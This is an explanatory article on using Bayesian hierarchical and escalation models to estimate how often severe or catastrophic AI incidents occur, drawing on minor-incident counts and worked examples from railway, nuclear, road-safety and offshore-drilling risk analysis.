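# Bayesian hierarchical models that pool AI incident data across severity levels

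## Why can't severe AI incidents be estimated from their own record?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Public databases add hundreds of them each year, and most are minor. Few involve many deaths or very large losses, and some of the harms that worry experts most, such as a terrorist attack with a pathogen designed by AI, have never happened. Bayesian hierarchical models are statistical models that share information between groups of data. Analysts in other industries use them to estimate the rates of accidents that have seldom or never occurred. For AI, such a model would combine counts of minor incidents with expert judgement to estimate how often to expect severe ones. Nobody appears to have published a complete model of this kind for AI, though the components exist separately.

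Incident counts rely on a scale of harm divided into severity tiers, for instance minor, moderate, severe and catastrophic. An incident reaches a tier if it causes harm at that level or above, so a fatal accident adds one to the minor and moderate counts as well as the severe one.

### The empty tier

The obvious estimate of an event's rate is the number of events divided by the observation time. For a severity tier that no incident has reached, this gives zero, which hardly anyone believes, so the useful question is how small the rate is. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, describe a 2013 broadcast about a Canadian gas pipeline. One speaker called the safety of certain joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure there, and an opponent replied that the risk might be very small but could not be zero.

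Quigley, Bedford and Walls describe this problem in *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes*, using Britain's railways, where the safety board's risk model covers 122 kinds of hazardous event. Suppose an event has a true rate of one in 20 years. There is a 0.6 chance that it won't happen in ten years, in which case the estimate from its own record is zero. If it then happens in year eleven, the estimate jumps to 0.091 a year, or one in eleven years, although the true rate hasn't changed.

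The 0.6 comes from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently and at a constant rate. The rate, written λ, is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. Exposure, written t, is the amount of time, use or distance over which incidents could have occurred. The probability of seeing exactly n events is

P(n) = (λt)ⁿ e^(−λt) / n!

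With λ = 0.05 events a year and t = 10 years, the expected number of events is 0.5. The probability of no events is e^(−0.5), or 0.61, the probability of exactly one is 0.30, and the probability of two or more is 0.09. Dividing the number of events by ten years therefore gives an estimate of 0, 0.1, or at least 0.2 a year, but never the true rate of 0.05.

The rates of rarer events are even harder to estimate. An event with a rate of one in 100 years has a 0.90 chance of not occurring in ten years, and one with a rate of one in 1,000 years has a 0.99 chance. Ten years without an event are almost equally likely under both rates, so they are very little evidence for one over the other.

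The choice of exposure measure matters as much as the incident count. Quigley and colleagues use train miles. For AI, calendar time is a poor measure because usage grows so fast. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI systems, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compare an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI with an index of its usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%. Over those two years, incidents roughly quadrupled and usage grew about twentyfold, so the rate per unit of usage fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and that the indices combine very different phenomena.

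They also see the worst incidents getting worse over a similar period. In 2022 the notable case was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths. These are a few public cases, not a measured trend. But the overall incident rate can fall while the rate of the most severe incidents rises, and a model that estimates the second from the first has to allow for that.

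### An upper limit is not an estimate

Even when no events have been recorded, classical statistics can put an upper limit on their probability. If an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, an upper 95% confidence limit known as the Rule of Three. For a Poisson process observed for t years without an event, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 3/t events a year. Ten years without an event therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 0.3 a year, or about one event every three years, which is little reassurance when the event is a catastrophe.

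Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, first illustrate such limits with a new contrast agent for medical imaging. None of the 167 patients who had received it had suffered a serious reaction, whereas the old agent caused one in about 0.15% of patients. The Rule of Three puts the upper limit for the new agent at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, mostly because so few patients had received the new agent.

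Using the limit as a cautious estimate can also understate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The limit on the false-positive rate was then 3/13,000, which implied a probability of just under 2% that she had the disorder. Replacing the limit with an average that also drew on medical experts' knowledge of the test raised that probability to about 5%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analyst should report everything known about a rate, including how uncertain it is, and that caution should be applied later, when the decision is made.

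### Who needs a number

Regulators are one audience for risk estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible scheme in which developers model the risks of their systems and regulators compare the results with tolerance thresholds fixed in advance. Europe already has part of such a scheme. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* belongs to a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, and it commits signatories to set and justify criteria for the risks they will accept. They must also estimate risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as assessing how probable and how severe each identified systemic risk is.

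Suppose a regulator's threshold for some catastrophe were one in 10,000 years. By the Rule of Three, a developer relying only on its record would need 30,000 years of exposure without that catastrophe to show, with 95% confidence, that its systems stayed below the threshold. Running thousands of deployments in parallel would reduce the calendar time needed, but only if they failed independently. Trout and colleagues note that three providers supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so a single defect could affect many of them at once.

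Insurers usually enter a new market by offering limited cover and waiting for losses to accumulate, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains. When a new risk could be catastrophic, they cannot safely wait, and typically they leave the market. No systematic history of claims exists for AI agents, so *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which works out how insurance for them might operate, uses loss records from elsewhere to check how large a loss could be. It does not use those records to estimate how often losses will occur.

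Collecting incident data for more years would not fully solve this problem, because a count from two years ago describes different systems doing different work. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that AI agents can complete unaided is doubling roughly every four months, and they expect models built on past losses to lag behind the technology.

### Prior and posterior

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about the unknown rate before using the data. Combining the prior with the data produces an updated distribution, the posterior. Touzet and colleagues recommend this approach for AI because experts can formally express their beliefs as a prior and revise them using limited evidence.

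For Poisson counts the usual prior is the gamma distribution. It has two parameters, a shape a and a rate b (the name is unlucky, since b behaves like an amount of exposure), and its mean is a/b. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). The probability of n events in exposure t is, as a function of λ, proportional to λⁿ e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(a+n−1) e^(−(b+t)λ)

which is again a gamma distribution, now with shape a + n and rate b + t. Its mean is

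(a + n) / (b + t)

The prior acts like an earlier record of *a* events in *b* years. To update it, the analyst adds the number of new events to *a* and the number of new years to *b*.

In the railway example, a prior with a = 1 and b = 20 has a mean of one event in 20 years. After ten years without an event, the posterior mean falls to one in 30 years. If the event happens in year eleven, it rises to 2/31, or about one in 15 years. The estimate stays above zero and changes much less than the raw one. But other priors with the same mean behave quite differently.

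| Prior (a, b) | Prior mean | After ten years with no event | After an event in year eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 2 | one in 20 years | one in 120 years | one in 12 years |
| 1, 20 | one in 20 years | one in 30 years | one in 15 years |
| 10, 200 | one in 20 years | one in 21 years | one in 19 years |

All three analysts start from the same best guess and see the same data, but they differ in how confident they are in that guess. After ten years without a severe incident, the highest of their estimates is almost six times the lowest.

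When there are few or no events, an analyst can't avoid the choice of prior by using one designed to carry no information. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, finds that conventional priors of this type pull estimates most strongly when the number of observed events is small. Two standard choices for a Poisson rate are a = 1 and a = 0.5, each with b = 0. After ten years without an event, the first gives a mean rate of one event in ten years and the second gives one in twenty. Winkler and colleagues found similar sensitivity with the contrast agent, where the 95% point of the posterior ranged from nearly zero to 1.8% depending on which supposedly neutral prior they used.

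They prefer to base the prior on what people know. For the new agent, they used the old agent's risk of 0.15% as the prior mean and assumed a 95% chance that the true risk was below 0.75%. The prior that fits these two assumptions carries as much weight as data from 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the mean estimated risk falls to 0.022%. Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which assumption to dispute.

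### Several groups, several tiers

A prior can come from judgement or, as in hierarchical models, from other data. Suppose customer-service chatbots have caused six severe incidents in 20 units of usage, while coding agents, which are newer, have caused none in 2 units. Estimating each group alone gives 0.3 incidents per unit for the chatbots and zero for the coding agents. Merging the groups gives both a rate of 6/22, or about 0.27, but ignores any real difference between them.

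Partial pooling treats each group's rate as a draw from a shared distribution, which serves as the prior for every group. If that distribution is a gamma with a = 1 and b = 4, the estimate is 7/24, or 0.29, for the chatbots and 1/6, or 0.17, for the coding agents. The chatbots' estimate stays close to their own record because that record is long, while the coding agents' estimate comes mostly from the shared distribution because their record is short. In a hierarchical model, the data also help estimate a and b, which requires more than two groups. Quigley and colleagues had 59 kinds of derailment, over half of which had not occurred in six years. Insurers have used a version of this weighting for about a century, predicting a customer's claims from both the customer's own history and the average for similar customers.

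Severity tiers do not fit this scheme as they stand. Merging them would give catastrophes the same rate as wrong refunds. Drawing their rates from one shared distribution is not much better, because it treats the tiers as interchangeable before the data arrive. They are not interchangeable, since every incident that reaches the catastrophic tier also reaches the minor one, so the catastrophic rate cannot exceed the minor rate. The model needs an assumption about how the rate at one tier relates to the rate at another. A simple one uses an escalation probability, the chance that an incident which reaches one tier goes on to reach the next.

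If 400 incidents a year reach the minor tier and one in 1,000 of them would become catastrophic, a catastrophe should occur about every two and a half years. If the proportion is one in 100,000, it should occur about every 250 years. The number of minor incidents comes from the record, but the record alone cannot provide the proportion while the top tier is empty. Any model of this kind therefore raises two questions: what grounds there are for treating minor incidents as evidence about severe ones, and how much of the final estimate comes from the counts rather than the judgement of whoever supplied the link between tiers and the priors.

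Judgements of the same risk can differ widely. Trout and colleagues recount that in the early decades of commercial nuclear power, insurers expected about one serious incident in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

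## How does partial pooling work on incident counts?

An analyst can pool incident counts across groups within one severity tier without linking that tier to the others. The groups might be developers, products or kinds of harm. Each group has its own incident count and exposure, and the analyst wants a rate for all of them, including those with no incidents.

### The gamma-Poisson model

The usual model has two layers. In the upper layer, each group's incident rate λ is drawn from a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, which all groups share. In the lower layer, the group's count n over exposure t is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean λt. The analyst sees only the counts and exposures, and has to infer the incident rates, a, and b.

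To fit a and b, the analyst needs the probability of a count when the group's rate is unknown. Averaging the Poisson probabilities over every rate that the gamma distribution allows gives the negative binomial distribution:

P(n) = Γ(a + n) / (Γ(a) n!) × (b / (b + t))^a × (t / (b + t))^n

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The mean count is at/b, and the variance is (1 + t/b) times the mean. A Poisson variance equals its mean, and the extra variance here reflects how much the groups' rates differ. Mayerson, in *A Bayesian View of Credibility*, cites car-insurance data with a mean accident frequency of 0.163 and a variance of 0.193. AI incident counts also vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, so *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), a study of security risks in language-model applications, uses the negative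 binomial.

The fitted a and b are the values that make the observed counts most probable. Each group's estimate is then its posterior mean, which rearranges into a weighted average:

(a + n) / (b + t) = z × (n / t) + (1 − z) × (a / b), where z = t / (t + b)

A group's estimate is a weighted average of its own record, n/t, with weight z = t/(t + b), and the pool's average, a/b, with weight 1 − z. (Quigley and colleagues write z as k/(k + β), with k for exposure and β for b.) The two get equal weight when the group's exposure, t, equals b. When the groups differ greatly, the fitted b is small and even a short record gets a lot of weight. When the groups are similar, b is large and most estimates end up near the pool's average. The weight z also equals m/(m + a), where m = at/b is the count expected at the pool's average.

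Actuaries used a weight of this form long before they could justify it. In credibility theory, an insurer sets the new rate at Z times the latest claims experience plus 1 − Z times the existing rate, where Z = n/(n + K), n is the amount of data and K is a constant. According to Mayerson, Whitney realised in 1918 that K should vary, but kept it fixed for convenience. Arthur Bailey later derived the formula from Bayes' theorem. For Poisson claims and a gamma prior, K equals the prior mean divided by the prior variance, which is b.

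Buhlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, then showed that the formula does not depend on the gamma or Poisson distribution. It has the smallest expected squared error of all estimates that are a straight-line function of a group's average, provided K equals the average variance within groups divided by the variance between them. The point estimate is therefore fairly reliable even if the rates do not follow a gamma distribution, but the range of uncertainty around it still depends on that assumption.

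### Train derailments in Britain

Quigley and colleagues fitted the model to 59 types of passenger-train derailment. There had been 66 derailments in six years, and 32 of the types (54%) had never occurred. If every type had the same rate, a Poisson distribution would imply that only about 33% of types had no derailments. The fitted negative binomial, with a = 0.43 and b = 595 million train miles, implies between 54% and 58%.

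Some types had 257 million miles of exposure a year and the rest had 310 million. Over six years that comes to 1.54 billion and 1.86 billion miles, so the weights on a type's own record are 1.54/(1.54 + 0.595) = 0.72 and 1.86/(1.86 + 0.595) = 0.76.

For a type with the lower exposure and no derailments, the estimate is 0.43 divided by 2.14 billion miles, or 0.20 derailments per billion miles. This is between the type's own rate of zero and the pool's average of 0.72. It equals one derailment every 19 years, compared with about one every five years at the pool's average. For a type with six derailments, pooling lowers the estimate from the type's own rate of 3.9 per billion miles to 3.0.

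The railway safety board already had estimates for these events, based on experience and expert judgement. Most were close to the new estimates, which were higher for 32 of the 59 event types. This agreement doesn't show that either method predicts derailments well.

### A test against later failures

Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, had enough data to test predictions. They estimated each plant's failure rate for five kinds of component in American nuclear power plants, using data from 1998 to 2000, and compared the estimates with the failures observed from 2001 to 2015.

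Pooling reduced error on average. Three methods had the lowest errors, sometimes about half those from the plants' own records: a version that assumes no particular shape for the shared distribution, another pooling method called the James–Stein estimator, and simply giving every plant the industry average. The other pooled versions, including those that fit a gamma distribution, performed more like the plants' own records. The success of the industry average surprised Gribok and colleagues, because a statistical test had firmly rejected the idea that all plants had the same rate. With only three years of data, the noise in each plant's record evidently caused more error than ignoring the differences between plants.

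Even the best pooled method made some estimates worse. For motor-driven pumps, it improved on the plant's own record at 66 plants and did worse at 33. Over all five components, it did worse in 75 of 218 cases. The estimate could be much worse where a plant really had an unusually high failure rate, because pooling pulled its estimate down towards the others. An AI developer whose systems were far more dangerous than its rivals' would benefit from the same underestimate until its own record was long enough to outweigh the pool.

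### How well do the data determine the pool?

The derailment estimates come from empirical Bayes, which fits a and b to the data and then treats them as known. Full Bayes gives a and b a prior of their own. It computes an estimate for every plausible pair of values and averages the results, weighting each pair by its posterior probability:

p(λ | all counts) = ∫∫ p(λ | n, a, b) p(a, b | all counts) da db

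Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, object that the empirical version uses the same data twice, once to choose the prior and again to update it. The empirical version leaves out the uncertainty in a and b, so its intervals are too narrow. Its answer also depends on the fitting method, as the derailment study shows on a small scale. Quigley and colleagues also fitted the pool with simpler formulas based on the mean and variance of the counts, and got a = 0.55 and b = 832 million miles. Those values raise the estimate for the type with no derailments from 0.20 to 0.23 per billion miles.

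The uncertainty left out is much larger than that. Quigley and colleagues' joint 95% confidence region for the two parameters includes values of b from 0.3 to 2.5 billion miles. As b increases across that range, the weight on a lower-exposure type's own record falls from 0.84 to 0.38. If the pool's average stays at 0.72, the estimate for such a type that has never occurred rises from 0.12 to 0.45 per billion miles. Even with 59 groups, the estimate that matters most has almost a fourfold range, which the single figure of 0.20 doesn't show.

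For two decades, drug-safety regulators have used an empirical Bayes method, built on the gamma-Poisson model, to find drugs with unexpectedly many reports of a particular side effect. The method pools thousands of combinations of drug and side effect. Polson and colleagues say that full Bayes gives nearly the same answers because there are enough combinations to estimate the shared distribution precisely. They warn that empirical Bayes can be far off when there are few groups and a lot of variability within each.

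*Poisson Empirical Bayes via Gamma-Smoothed Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (Kim, 2026) offers better intervals without full Bayes, but its method also relies on having many groups. It replaces the single gamma distribution with a mixture of gammas and constructs intervals that contain the true rates as often as they should, on average across the groups. The proof covers the limit as the number of groups grows, and an illustration of the fitted distribution uses 1,000 observations. A comparison of seven kinds of AI harm, or a dozen developers, has far fewer groups, so full Bayes is safer there, although the prior on a and b will then influence the result.

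### Crash rates on Ohio's roads

Road safety engineers routinely use the empirical Bayes version. Suppose an engineer expects four crashes a year on a stretch of road, based on similar roads, but it had twelve. If the shape parameter is 5, the weight on the road's own record is 4/(4 + 5), and the estimate is about seven and a half crashes. The calculation fits in a spreadsheet, but it assumes the traffic volume is known.

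Ohio had measured traffic on only 31% of its 408,304 road segments. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) therefore uses a full Bayesian model that treats the missing volumes as unknowns and estimates them together with the crash rates, using 2.9 million crashes from 2013 to 2025. The 280,283 missing volumes were too many for the algorithm, so the study had to fit the model to a sample of 120,468 segments, although Polson and colleagues write that the computation required for full Bayes has fallen to near zero. A model of a few dozen AI incident groups would be well within what the algorithm can handle.

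The study scored each version of its model by the probability it gave to a road segment's crash count when that segment was left out, adding up the logarithms of these probabilities across segments. Partial pooling across seven classes of road scored 4,780 points higher than a single set of coefficients for all roads, with a standard error of 225. This difference is equivalent to about 4% more probability per segment.

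Modeling exposure more flexibly gained 9,394 points, roughly twice as much. The earlier version assumed that crashes rise in proportion to a segment's length and that traffic has the same effect on every class of road. It predicted 1.4 to 1.6 times the observed number of crashes on the busiest and longest segments. In the revised version, doubling the traffic raises expected crashes by 40% to 62%, depending on the class of road. These comparisons are all between fully Bayesian versions, so they measure the gains from pooling and a better exposure model, but not the gain from using full Bayes instead of empirical Bayes. For roads with good traffic data, where a point estimate is enough, the study still recommends the spreadsheet.

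A simulation in the same study shows that estimating exposure before fitting the crash model can bias the results. The simulated data covered 5,000 road segments, with crashes growing in proportion to traffic raised to the power 0.70 and 70% of the traffic volumes hidden. Estimating the missing volumes and the crash model together recovered a power of 0.701. Filling in the missing volumes from the roads' characteristics before fitting the crash model gave 0.389, with a narrow interval that excluded the true value.

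AI exposure data have similar gaps. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that exposure estimates typically have to combine several partial sources. An error that multiplied every group's exposure by the same factor would leave the weights unchanged, because b would change by that factor too. Overstating only one group's exposure is worse, because it makes that group's own rate look lower and gives that rate more weight.

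AI incidents may not rise in proportion to use. In Trout and colleagues' indices, incidents rose about fourfold while usage rose about twentyfold. This is consistent with an 80% fall in the rate per use, but equally consistent with incidents growing as usage to the power 0.46 and no improvement in safety. On roads, such a pattern has a known explanation, which is that drivers adjust to heavier traffic. Whether anything comparable happens with AI is an open question.

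### Which groups belong in one pool?

All these estimates depend on which groups the analyst puts together. Quigley and colleagues tried splitting the derailments into two pools according to their annual mileage, and judged that the estimates had not changed much. In absolute terms that is right. In relative terms the types with no derailments changed a good deal, as the fitted values show when converted to derailments per billion miles:

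| Type of derailment | Own record | One pool of 59 types | Two separate pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in six years, lower mileage | 0 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| None in six years, higher mileage | 0 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Six in six years, lower mileage | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The two types that have never occurred have nearly equal estimated rates when they share one pool, but one rate is more than three times the other when they are in separate pools. The data were not enough to determine which arrangement was better. For the type with six derailments, whose estimate changed most, the observed count was 0.83 times as probable under the smaller pool as under the larger one.

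Quigley and colleagues point out that pooling can be abused. Adding very rare hazards that have never happened lowers the pool's average, and with it the estimate for every other hazard. Another 59 such hazards with similar mileage would halve the raw average. They suggest that experts decide which hazards belong together, on grounds other than the counts.

Pooling requires exchangeability. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, defines a set of unknown quantities as exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same in whatever order one labels them. In his example of a drug trial, responses from men and women at several doses are not exchangeable, because the labels carry information, but responses within one sex, ethnic group and dose often are. A theorem that goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti implies that if an analyst judges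 the groups' rates to be exchangeable, they must behave like random draws from some shared distribution, which is the model's upper layer and need not be a gamma.

Rates can be exchangeable without being equal or even similar. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to treating schools as exchangeable because the records showed that they differed widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) replies that he had confused "exchangeable" with "identical". The shared distribution accounts for differences that nobody can predict, and if they are large the model will pool very little. The analyst can include differences known beforehand, such as schools' past results, as predictors. The analyst can also leave them out, but *Hierarchical Modeling*, a tutorial on these methods, warns that this can be a very poor choice.

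Developers within one severity tier could meet this condition, given predictors for known differences such as how many of their products act without supervision. Kinds of harm could also meet it. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, whose data *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses, contained 1,498 incidents in seven domains in June 2026. The counts ranged from 567 incidents involving malicious actors to 24 involving socioeconomic and environmental harms. If the domains had equal exposure, matching the mean and variance of the counts would give a shape parameter of about 1.3. Pooling would then raise the estimate for the smallest domain only from 24 to 25.

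Pooling would matter much more for severe incidents. Suppose there were three, an average of 0.43 per domain, and the shape was still 1.3. The weight on a domain's own record would be only 0.25, and a domain without a severe incident would get an estimate of 0.32. However, three incidents are too few to estimate the shape, so this example takes it from the full set of counts, which already assumes a relationship between the tiers.

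The severity tiers are not exchangeable, because the analyst knows their order beforehand. Their counts also overlap, but the model treats each count as a separate Poisson draw.

Partial pooling can give perverse results unless the model explicitly links the severity tiers. Suppose that one year has 400 minor incidents, 40 moderate, 4 severe and no catastrophic ones. Fitting a shared gamma distribution to the mean and variance of those four counts gives an estimated catastrophic rate of 0.33 a year. If the minor count doubles to 800 and nothing else changes, that estimate falls to 0.29, because the counts now differ more and the model pools them less.

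## How can one severity tier inform the next?

An analyst can connect severity tiers in four main ways: through a chain of escalation probabilities, rates that vary together across groups, a curve fitted through all the tiers, or a measured cause that affects every tier. Each method gives an estimate for a tier with no recorded incidents, but relies on an assumption that the analyst cannot confirm from that tier's record.

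### The escalation chain

The chain treats a severe accident as a minor incident that went further. If λ₁ is the rate of incidents reaching the lowest of four tiers, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of escalating from each tier to the next, the catastrophic rate is

λ₄ = λ₁ × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

*A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* (Chow, Oliver and Vignaux, 1990) formally introduced this idea to estimate the chance of a core melt, the most severe kind of reactor accident. The number of incidents in the lowest tier follows a Poisson distribution with rate λ₁. Each incident escalates independently with probability p₁, so the number that escalate follows a binomial distribution given the total. The escalated incidents then follow a Poisson distribution with rate λ₁p₁, so the same step can be repeated at the next tier. The model also accounts for the overlap between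 the counts, because it treats severe incidents as minor ones that escalated.

The chain assumes that every incident in a tier has the same chance of escalating, whatever happened to the others. That chance is the proportion of incidents in the tier that also reach the next one. Catastrophes don't have to develop gradually, because an accident that is catastrophic from the start still counts as reaching every lower tier.

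The usual prior for an escalation probability is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b). It covers the values from 0 to 1, has a mean of a/(a + b), and has the same effect as having already observed *a* incidents that escalated and *b* that did not. If s of N new incidents escalate, the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + N − s).

The Dirichlet distribution does the same job when the analyst wants to sort incidents into several tiers at once. Tewari and Paiva (2022), in *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments*, use it for injuries at industrial sites. Their scale has six levels, from no injury to several deaths. The prior gives each level k a weight α_k, which acts like a number of earlier incidents, and the expected number of incidents at that level is

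(expected total) × α_k / (sum of all the weights)

The paper compares hazards by multiplying the expected number of incidents at each of the six levels by a loss of 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, then adding the results. Levels with no recorded incidents can dominate this total. If 1,000 incidents all caused the slightest kind of injury and every level has a starting weight of one, the expected loss per incident is about 12, and 83% of it comes from the level for multiple deaths. With starting weights of 0.1, the expected loss is 2.1, even though both sets weight all levels equally.

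The number of severity tiers also affects how many minor incidents an analyst initially expects to become catastrophes. Chow and colleagues proved that the chain keeps its structure when an analyst reclassifies the severity levels, but the priors have to change too. A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every escalation probability as equally plausible and has a mean of one half. If the scale has a single step from minor to catastrophic, an analyst with a flat prior expects half of all minor incidents to become catastrophes. With three steps and a flat prior on each, the expected proportion is one in eight.

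### Why the number of minor incidents cancels out

Suppose that N incidents reached the minor tier in t years and none of them became severe. Under a Beta(a, b) prior, the mean escalation probability is now a/(a + b + N). Multiplying it by the observed minor rate, N/t, gives the estimated severe rate:

(N / t) × a / (a + b + N) = (a / t) × N / (a + b + N)

The last fraction is always below one and approaches one as N grows, so the estimate rises towards a/t but never passes it. Under a flat prior, the estimate is about one severe incident per t years, whether there were 100 minor incidents or 10,000.

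This happens because each extra minor incident raises the estimated minor rate but, since it did not escalate, also lowers the estimated escalation probability. When N is large, these effects cancel. An analyst who ignored the minor incidents and used the neutral gamma prior with shape 1 would also get 1/t.

The table shows the estimated annual number of severe incidents after ten years without one. The two informative priors both have a mean of one escalation in 1,000, but the second has ten times the weight.

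| Minor incidents in ten years | Flat prior, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 999) | Beta(10, 9,990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.0091 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.91 |

With 100 minor incidents, the two informative priors give nearly the same estimate, about a tenth of the flat prior's. In this range the estimate grows almost in proportion to the minor count, as one would hope. With 10,000 minor incidents, a proportion of one in 1,000 would imply ten severe incidents, but there were none. That evidence mostly overrides the weaker prior but only half overrides the stronger one, so the two estimates now differ more than fivefold.

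With several tiers, more of the data cancels out. In the earlier example of a year with 400 minor, 40 moderate, 4 severe and no catastrophic incidents, multiplying the minor count by the observed proportions, 40/400 and 4/40, gives 4, the severe count. The catastrophic estimate therefore depends on those four incidents and the prior for the last step. With a flat prior on every step, the estimate is 0.81 incidents a year. It is still 0.81 if the minor count doubles, whereas it fell under partial pooling without a link.

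*Forecasting severe nuclear accidents*, a report on the escalation model from the University of California, Berkeley, describes its forecasts as more accurate than those based only on the most severe accidents, meaning that they are less uncertain. A narrower range is not necessarily closer to the truth. Under a flat prior, if no top-tier incidents had been recorded, a large number of minor incidents would not even narrow the range, because the whole posterior, not only its mean, approaches the one from the severe record alone.

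Minor incidents can improve the estimate for severe ones only if the analyst has an informative prior on escalation, has data from other groups where severe incidents did occur, or assumes that one step of the severity scale resembles another. Chow and colleagues took the first approach, basing their priors on extensive engineering judgement about core melts.

### Evidence on escalation from precursors

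Such priors can come from the failure records of individual safety systems. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to analyse precursors, the minor events and near misses that could have led to severe accidents. Its analysts place each precursor on an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. The steps towards an accident are failures of equipment and people. Because these also occur in tests and small incidents, most of them have a record even when the accident at the end of the tree has never happened.

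Cooke, Ross and Stern (2011), in *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, work through a case from the Dresden plant in Illinois, where a reactor failed to shut down automatically at a low water level. The fault lasted 360 hours. The kind of event that would have made it dangerous had an estimated frequency of 0.56 a year, which gives a probability of 0.56 × 360/8,760, or 0.023, for that period. Severe core damage would then have followed if the operator had missed the low level (probability 0.005), or had noticed it but the emergency condenser had failed to cool the core (0.995 × 0.005). The probability of core damage given this precursor was

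0.023 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005) = 0.000229

or about one in 4,400. Adding up these probabilities for all the precursors in a period, and dividing by the reactor-years, gives an estimated accident rate without a single accident.

This avoids the cancellation because the escalation probability comes from evidence outside the incident count, but the result is only as reliable as that evidence. The operator error rate is generic, not specific to Dresden. If operators missed the low level one time in 20 instead of one in 200, the result would be five and a half times as high.

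The calculation also treats the operator's mistake and the condenser's failure as independent. If two systems each fail independently once in 100 attempts, both fail once in 10,000. If the second fails in one of every ten cases where the first has failed, both fail once in 1,000. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) points out that precursor data can expose a false assumption of independence, because precursors involving both failures will occur more often than they would if the failures were independent. Analysts can notice the excess before the remaining safeguards fail.

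Such checks matter because the wider method of calculating nuclear risk from separate failure probabilities has a poor record. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared the industry's predicted accident frequencies with the accidents that had occurred. Under some simplifying assumptions about how accidents are distributed, the record ruled out the predictions at a very high confidence level. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* also criticises the method for predicting events poorly and underestimating incidents that cascade into failures. In a cascade, one failure makes the next more likely, so multiplying the separate probabilities underestimates the chance that they all occur.

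Tewari and Paiva use evidence that is easier to collect, an assessor's judgement of each incident. The assessor records the actual injury and the worst one that could have resulted. The model adds one to the Dirichlet weight for the actual level. It then adds one to the weight for the potential level, and scales down the weights from the actual level upwards so that this second addition leaves their total unchanged. A dropped tool that hits nobody but could have killed someone therefore counts as evidence about deaths.

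These judgements strongly affect the estimates. Suppose that nobody is ever hurt, and that assessors judge one near miss in ten to have been potentially fatal and the rest harmless. As near misses accumulate, the estimated proportion of incidents that are fatal approaches one in 20. The estimated rate of deaths then rises in proportion to the number of near misses, without the ceiling of a/t, but it depends directly on how readily assessors judge a near miss to have been potentially fatal.

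### Offshore blowouts

In April 2010 a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well, destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. According to Cooke and colleagues, American offshore drilling had 126 blowouts from 1971 to 2006, none of them nearly as severe.

With a flat prior, the chain turns this record into an estimate of (126/36) × 1/128, or one such disaster in 37 years. Ten times as many blowouts would have barely changed the estimate, to one in 36 years. The method would have given the same answer for any disaster that had not happened in those 36 years, however implausible, so Deepwater Horizon, which came four years after the record ended, does not count as a success for it.

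The blowouts were also a mixed group. In 77 of them, the drill struck a shallow pocket of gas before reaching the target rock. Cementing problems, which contributed to the 2010 disaster, accompanied 26% of blowouts up to 1991 and 46% after that. If blowouts with failed cement are more likely to escalate, a single escalation probability for the whole period is wrong. Removing the 77 shallow blowouts would hardly change the estimate under a flat prior, but would cut it by more than half under a strong informative prior.

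After 2010 several studies applied hierarchical models to precursors of this kind. Khakzad, Khakzad and Khan (2014), in *Probabilistic risk assessment of major accidents*, collected data from various rigs on leaks, failures of the blowout preventer (the equipment meant to seal the well), and kicks. A kick is a flow of oil or gas into the well when the pressure in the rock exceeds the pressure of the drilling fluid. The pooled data give an informative prior for each step of an event tree, and an analyst can then update these priors with near-accident data from a particular rig.

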